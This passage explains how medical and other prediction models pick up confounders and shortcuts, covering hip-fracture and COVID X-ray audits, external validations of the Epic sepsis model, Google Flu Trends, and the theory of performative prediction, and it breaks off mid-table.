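An auditor who has records of the likely confounders can choose test patients so that the confounders no longer predict the disease. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Radiologists had noted a fracture in 3% of them.

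Their network's AUC for fracture was 0.78. From the same images, other models predicted five patient traits and 14 details of the hospital's procedures, including which scanner took the picture (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A priority order reflects what the doctor already suspects, as does the timing of blood tests in the kidney-injury records. A model that used only such procedural details, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

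The team kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired each with an image from a similar patient who had no fracture. They repeated this without changing the model, matching patients on more characteristics each time.

| How the team chose patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
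| Also similar in scanner, department, priority and other procedures | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). An auditor who had matched only on age and sex, as some researchers do, would have found nothing wrong.

Matching could in principle make the task too hard for any model, so a comparison is useful. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and that model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The model located the hip joint, then examined it at high resolution, which removed many of the clues at the edges of the image. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian records contained fewer characteristics to match.

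The Mount Sinai model was also simple. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased fine fracture lines, and trained on only 572 images with fractures. The experiment shows that confounders can account for all of a model's apparent skill, though the Australian result shows that this isn't always the case.

### Changing the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly, as the scanner tag did in the hospital example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what the models had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are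 not suitable*, they eventually audited hundreds of variants, because developers had published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves.

The first dataset combined 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. In the second, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the second dataset. Models trained on the second had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first, so using positive and negative images from the same region did not prevent the failure.

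The drop might have occurred because COVID-19 was harder to see in the Valencia images. Patients there were labeled positive after a laboratory test and did not necessarily have visible lung damage, whereas the images in scientific papers probably showed clear cases. The team therefore counted a Valencia patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and simpler models did not reduce it.

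To find the features responsible, the team used *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most influence a model's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the left-right tokens, the corners of the image or the patient's shoulders. A second network, trained to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, also altered the tokens and borders.

Following these findings, the team swapped the tokens between a positive and a negative X-ray and left the rest of each image unchanged. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features still supported that answer. Any crude edit might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score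 as much as the token swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

Some of these shortcuts also worked on the other dataset. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. Even the external AUC of 0.76 may overstate how much the models had learned about lungs, because a model can pass external validation by using a confounder that both hospitals share.

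Auditors can also check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate positive from negative cases, its property is a possible shortcut. The audit found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

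Dermatologists have run a cleaner version of the token experiment by changing the patient's skin instead of the picture. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that European regulators had approved for sale as a medical device. Researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin beside them with violet surgical ink and photographed them again. They then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that a model leaves unflagged.

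| Picture | Benign moles flagged | Specificity | Melanomas detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Each mole served as its own comparison, so the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. It is less certain why the network reacted to ink. Melanomas in its training data may have had ink beside them more often than benign moles did, but the experiment did not examine those data. The network also did better on cropped pictures than on uncropped pictures of unmarked skin, so something else around the moles may have been misleading it too, or it may work better on close-ups. In a later test, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on a picture. Four of the scale bars lowered specificity to between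 0% and 43.9%.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Some confounded features, unlike tokens and ink, are medically important. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

One program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there more than offset the added risk.

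A model trained on these records estimates the first of the two quantities below, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the second:

P(death | asthma, treated as doctors usually treat asthmatic patients)

P(death | asthma, sent home)

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. The model correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthmatic patients and ranks them as lower risk than the others. If the hospital then sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home, about 200 die instead of 50.

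A held-out test can't detect this danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also received intensive care. External validation probably wouldn't detect it either, because other hospitals also treat asthma as a warning sign. The prediction becomes false only when the hospital acts on it and withdraws the intensive care that made it true.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight, had an AUC of 0.77 on the same dataset, but the team still chose it for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma error in the neural networks, but had no way to know what similar errors remained. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the networks might have classed them as safe to send home.

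Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, with a model that is both readable and flexible:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of a random forest, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this task.

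The asthma effect appeared again, along with two similar effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve, but this does not reveal the true risk for an asthmatic patient at home, because the data include few such patients. The expert has to get that number from other evidence.

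### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | How much skill remains when known confounders are equal | Unrecorded confounders stay in place |
| Changing the input | That a particular feature alters the prediction | The auditor must first suspect the feature |
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an image influence the output | A location does not identify the feature or explain its effect |
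| Readable models | How each input affects the risk for all patients | The inputs must mean something to a person |

Saliency maps are the easiest of these to misread. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model is relying on signs of infection or on one scanner's contrast. Maps also work poorly when a clue covers the whole image, as the hospital's signature did in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. They are most useful for suggesting which feature to alter, as in the COVID-19 audit.

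Altering the input gives the strongest evidence about a single feature, but a small token is much easier to swap than a difference in sharpness. Matching can handle clues that are spread across an image because it doesn't alter the images, but it requires detailed hospital records that public X-ray collections usually lack.

A readable model shows what that model learned from the data, but the auditor must assume that a neural network trained on the same data learned something similar. The pneumonia team assumed this about asthma without inspecting the neural networks. Readable models also suit tables better than images, because a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. Even with tables, a large model can have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they recommend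 sorting the terms by importance.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures after training on huge collections of images and text. Nobody can list every confounder in such a collection, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from 11,225 questions, out of 55,911, that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o proposed a misleading feature for 1,717 of them, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these proposals. In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model answers that it is raining.

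For each accepted question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The team kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more. The benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 such questions, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that have the misleading feature.

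On the original pictures, all 15 models that the team tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, and the best scored 37.9%. The scores were this low partly because the team had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures with misleading features, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

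The benchmark shows that large, general training sets do not eliminate shortcuts. It can't measure how common shortcuts are, because the strict selection kept 124 questions, or 0.2% of the original pool, and probably discarded other genuine cases. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may do better.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original pictures from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on generated pictures with misleading features, then tested it on types of feature absent from the training data. Its accuracy on original pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

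They interpret this as a sign that the models' ordinary performance depends partly on shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because that answer was wrong throughout its training. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced the loss but did not remove it, giving 71.2% on the original pictures and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

### When a confounded signal is harmless

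A model can safely use a confounded signal if the signal will keep its meaning where the model is used and nobody's response to the prediction will change that meaning. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they receive. As long as doctors keep sending these patients to intensive care, the model's low estimate of their risk is right, and raising it would make the forecast worse.

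Badgeley and colleagues point out that a system making diagnoses on its own can benefit from clues about the patient and the hospital's procedures, but a radiologist who receives the same score may count those clues twice, once in the score and once from the patient's notes. The team simulated this double counting by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss was small, but the radiologist could not tell which part of the score was new information.

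A model that performs consistently across hospitals may still rely on the wrong feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of the condition show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might then do well at every hospital that uses this treatment, yet miss new emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. To check for this, a hospital would have to test the model on X-rays taken before treatment.

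## What independent checks of deployed systems found

A model that detects the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung gives doctors no new information. Researchers found a similar problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts which hospital patients will develop *sepsis*, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone outside the company published a check of it.

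### The Michigan check

The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is a logistic regression that scores a patient's record from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The hospital issued an alert at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

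| Hospitalisations | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged. An alert might have helped the other 183, about one patient for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

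In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but also missed more patients with sepsis. It could not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on local records could have changed the AUC.

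Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a fair reading of the same figures, but a study of old records cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the alerts.

### Scores that follow the doctor

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's range may partly reflect which scores the researchers counted, since a later study at the same hospital found that the AUC depends heavily on that choice. Distribution shift could also contribute, because Michigan was not one of the hospitals that supplied the training data.

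In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They represented each hospitalisation by its highest score and calculated the AUC three times. The first calculation used every score up to discharge, and the second used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third and strictest also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis.

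| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis were the same in every row, so a distribution shift cannot explain the differences. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already started treatment, which Kamran and colleagues call *label leakage*.

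Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less information. To separate these effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Under the same restriction, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, which suggests that leakage caused less than half of Epic's drop.

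Using the highest score also puts the model at a disadvantage, because patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high one. They stayed a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. A model that raised alarms at random in 2% of hours would flag about 10% of patients observed for 5 hours and 82% of those observed for 86 hours, so its AUC would be well below 0.5. The scores could therefore have contained some early information despite the AUC of 0.47, but that result still shows that the 0.87 depended on scores that came too late to help.

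### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers infer it from the patient's record. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

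The easiest way to measure the effect of the sepsis definition is to test the same scores against several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Its AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance.

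Different interpretations of one definition can change a model's measured performance. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared three interpretations of when Sepsis-3 begins, using the same intensive care database. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178. The paper reports that changing the onset time altered the AUC by up to 6%, while the best model's advantage under any one definition was 1% to 5%.

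The official onset of sepsis may also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted this onset 4 hours ahead would still be 3 hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation.

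The AUCs Epic reported were 0.13 to 0.20 higher than the one measured at Michigan. Timing alone changed the AUC by 0.25 in Kamran and colleagues' data, and the choice of sepsis definition changed it by 0.09 at Mass General Brigham. These effects are large enough to explain the whole gap without distribution shift, but they don't rule it out. Determining exactly how much each factor contributed would require scoring Epic's original records and Michigan's by the same rules.

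### Differences between hospitals

Applying one method at several hospitals removes some of this ambiguity. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in patients whose test results are already abnormal for other reasons.

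Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained figures for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The correlation between a hospital's sepsis rate and its AUC is about −0.8, but it weakens to about −0.2 without the two hospitals that had sepsis rates of 12%, so the pattern depends largely on those two.

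Nine hospitals are also too few to separate causes that occur together. A hospital that treats many cancer patients is likely to have more sepsis and more patients with several conditions. Its doctors may also order tests earlier or record them differently. The study shows that the model's performance varied and gives hospitals with very sick patients a reason for caution, but it cannot identify which characteristic lowered the AUC.

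### The review of Epic's tools

Patel and colleagues searched for every external validation of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and combined the results for five tools.

| Tool predicts | Studies | Combined AUC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
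| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration tool nearly matched Epic's figure, so performance does not always drop outside the developer's hospitals. The averages do not reliably predict how a tool will perform at any one hospital, because at least 93% of the variation between results for each tool reflected real differences rather than chance.

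The sepsis average also rests on less evidence than one would expect from 922,754 encounters. Two of the three studies came from Michigan and covered overlapping dates, and the third supplied the results from the nine networked hospitals.

Selective publication could bias the review in either direction. Patel and colleagues warn that unfavourable results may be less likely to appear in journals, which would make the tools look better than they are. But hospitals that find nothing wrong with a famous product have little reason to publish, and striking failures attract attention, which could make the tools look worse. Patel and colleagues also excluded studies that did not report an AUC. The three sepsis studies do not include one by Cull and colleagues that, according to Dutta and colleagues, found an AUC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes. Nobody knows how many hospitals have checked these tools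 privately, so we cannot tell from the published studies what share of installations perform badly.

Epic responded that most of the studies examined its first-generation models, as TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports. The company pointed to a newer sepsis model that hospitals can adapt to their own patients.

### The second version

Epic began developing its new sepsis model in February 2021, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. The model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

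Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original and updated versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the updated version. The updated version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

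This test could favour the new model because the new model's alerts were live, while the original ran silently in the background. The study's definition of sepsis required a body fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ damage. If two patients have the same symptoms, but an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for only one, only that patient can count as a sepsis case, so the alert appears correct. This is a form of feedback because the prediction helps create the label used to judge it.

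Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. Tests without live alerts are more reassuring. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians could not see the scores, and the AUC under Sepsis-3 was still 0.89. Using only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but using only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75.

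The high AUCs partly reflect which patients the studies included. Michigan's studies of the original model covered people admitted to hospital, whereas 68% of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of those patients were at very low risk, so they were easy to rank below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Wong and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because both versions scored the same encounters.

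Each of the four health systems would also have needed a different threshold, ranging from 14 to 37, to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients would have had sepsis. The analysis left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest would catch about 42% of the total.

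### One patient, hundreds of scores

Because a sepsis model scores the same patient many times, one set of records can yield two very different AUCs. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. They used the second version without local retraining and hid its scores from clinicians.

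The usual patient-level method gives each hospitalisation one score. For patients with sepsis, the team took the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. The method ignores any false alarms that patients with sepsis triggered before those 8 hours. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. At Michigan, where these patients stayed much longer, using the highest score made the model look worse.

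The prediction-level method matches the clinician's experience more closely. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the team took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The hourly AUCs averaged 0.62. This method found about 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six by the patient-level method.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later alert that mattered. The result for hourly predictions may not apply at every hospital, since Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon at hospitals that had retrained the model.

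### A model that transferred, and what patients gained

A sepsis model can keep its performance in a new health system, as Duke Health's Sepsis Watch did. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Some of the researchers had worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke, so the check was external but not fully independent. The AUCs also can't be compared directly with the 0.63 at Michigan, because emergency departments see many low-risk patients.

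These AUCs don't measure whether patients benefited. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a model for children in two emergency departments and found that it performed worse than its vendor had reported. Yet after the model's introduction, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The alert prompted staff to hold a brief meeting about the child, and these meetings may have helped staff start treatment sooner.

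The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but chance could explain the difference. The study compared two periods, so other changes in care could explain the faster treatment.

Before-and-after comparisons are also less reliable when the alert changes who receives a diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about Cull and colleagues' study, which found that the odds of sepsis-related death in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. If greater awareness leads staff to record sepsis in 50 more patients with milder cases, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% (21 of 150) even though no lives were saved.

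### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Some deployments fail before the model makes a prediction. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers led by Emma Beede visited 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses were using the company's model to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. The system rejected photographs below a set quality, which made up about a fifth of the images from the first six months. Many clinics had no darkened room for taking the photographs. Patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed results for others.

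The laboratory experiment with an unfamiliar camera could not reveal this problem because it measured how retrained models graded the images they received. An AUC calculated only on accepted images could not reveal it either. If a model detects 90% of disease in the images it grades but rejects 21% of all images regardless of disease, it detects only 71% of disease among the people screened. Watching nurses take the photographs let the researchers identify causes that a table of predictions and diagnoses would not have shown.

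### Google Flu Trends

Outsiders had much less information when Google Flu Trends failed. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate current levels of flu-like illness in the United States from the volume of certain searches. Official reports of doctor visits took a week or two to appear, so a reliable estimate would have given health officials an earlier warning.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012 to 2013, it estimated roughly twice the official level of flu-like illness. A team led by the political scientist David Lazer reported in 2014 that the service's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. A simple forecast from earlier official reports would have been more accurate.

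Lazer's team suspected that changes to Google's search engine had contributed to the overestimates. Google had begun to suggest related searches and show possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms, and both features could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Heavy news coverage of flu may also have led healthy people to search for symptoms, but that could explain overestimates in one winter, not for nearly two years. Either cause would be an example of concept shift, because it would have changed the relation between searches and illness.

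The original method may also have been fragile from the start. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms could match the flu season by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball, for example, also peak in winter. A model that relied on such terms would have worked until flu arrived at an unusual time, as it did in 2009.

These explanations are compatible, and the record of errors cannot show how much each contributed. Testing them would have required the exact search terms and a way to switch the new search features off for some users, and only Google had both.

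## Theory and simulation of predictions that change their own data

In a mathematical model or a simulation, researchers can run the same history with and without feedback, whereas outsiders could not rerun Google Flu Trends with the new search features switched off. But researchers must first specify how people respond to predictions, and some results depend heavily on that choice.

### Stable and optimal models

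Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the standard theory of machine learning to models that affect their own data. They write θ for a model's settings, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The rule that links each model to its distribution is the *distribution map*. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it produces:

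performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the cases it will be used on. A held-out test measures only how well the model predicts, not its influence on the cases, since the test data were collected before deployment.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that this one produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk.

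For example, suppose a video site forecasts how many thousand views each new video will get and promotes videos according to their forecasts. The average number of views, in thousands, is 10 plus 0.5 times the forecast. For simplicity, the site gives every video the same forecast, and it retrains by setting the forecast to the latest average. The second column of numbers shows what happens if the forecast is multiplied by 1.2 instead of 0.5.

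| Forecast after | Response of 0.5 | Response of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First training, with no promotion | 10 | 10 |
| First retraining | 15 | 22 |
| Second retraining | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Third retraining | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Many retrainings | approaches 20 | grows without limit |

With a response of 0.5, the stable forecast is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. With a response of 1.2, the only forecast that would come true is −50, and each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from −50 by 1.2. A real site would eventually run out of viewers, so this response could not continue forever.

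Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, which limits how much the distribution can change for a given change in the model's settings. The *strong convexity* γ is the least upward curvature of the error around its minimum. When γ is larger, the best settings move less as the data change. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the settings change. When β is larger, the same change in the data can move the best settings further. For squared error in the video example, γ/β is 1, so a response of 0.5 meets the condition and a response of 1.2 does not.

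Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, bound how quickly retraining converges. After k retrainings, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

Retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions does not hold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. The optimal model always predicts 0.5 and is always wrong by 0.5. A navigation app could face a similar problem if drivers crowd onto every road that it predicts will be clear.

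The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may also converge without it. In Perdomo and colleagues' lending simulation, retraining in single small steps converged at some settings, although none of them met the condition for that version. The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, because their error is not strongly convex in their weights.

### A better score through a worse forecast

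The stable and optimal forecasts are both 20 in the video example, but Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which they differ. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on a feature x, which is 1 or −1, and on the model's own prediction:

prediction = 0.5 + θx

actual chance = 0.5 + μx + εθx

The model is scored by squared error. The stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

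| Model | Predicted chance of heads, x = 1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model's probabilities are too extreme, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because a stable model is always consistent with the data it produces, even when a better model exists. To find the optimal model, a developer has to know how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed.

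Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, provided the error is strongly convex and does not change too sharply with the data. A nearly optimal model may still be bad for the people concerned, because performative risk measures only prediction error. For example, a bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers risky may cause some of them to default, which makes its predictions look accurate.

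### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can harm patients and become more accurate as a result, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

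Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 70 of those with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, the numbers are 70 and 30. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients therefore survive for six months. The policy also widens the gap in survival between the groups, so the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive and those with fast-growing tumours will die, its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

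The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model classifies 100 people as at high risk of a heart attack and 100 as at low risk. Without treatment, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have one. Doctors who previously treated nobody now give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk.

| Use of the model | Outcome before | Outcome after | AUC before | AUC after |
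|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 120 survivors | 100 survivors | 0.60 | 0.70 |
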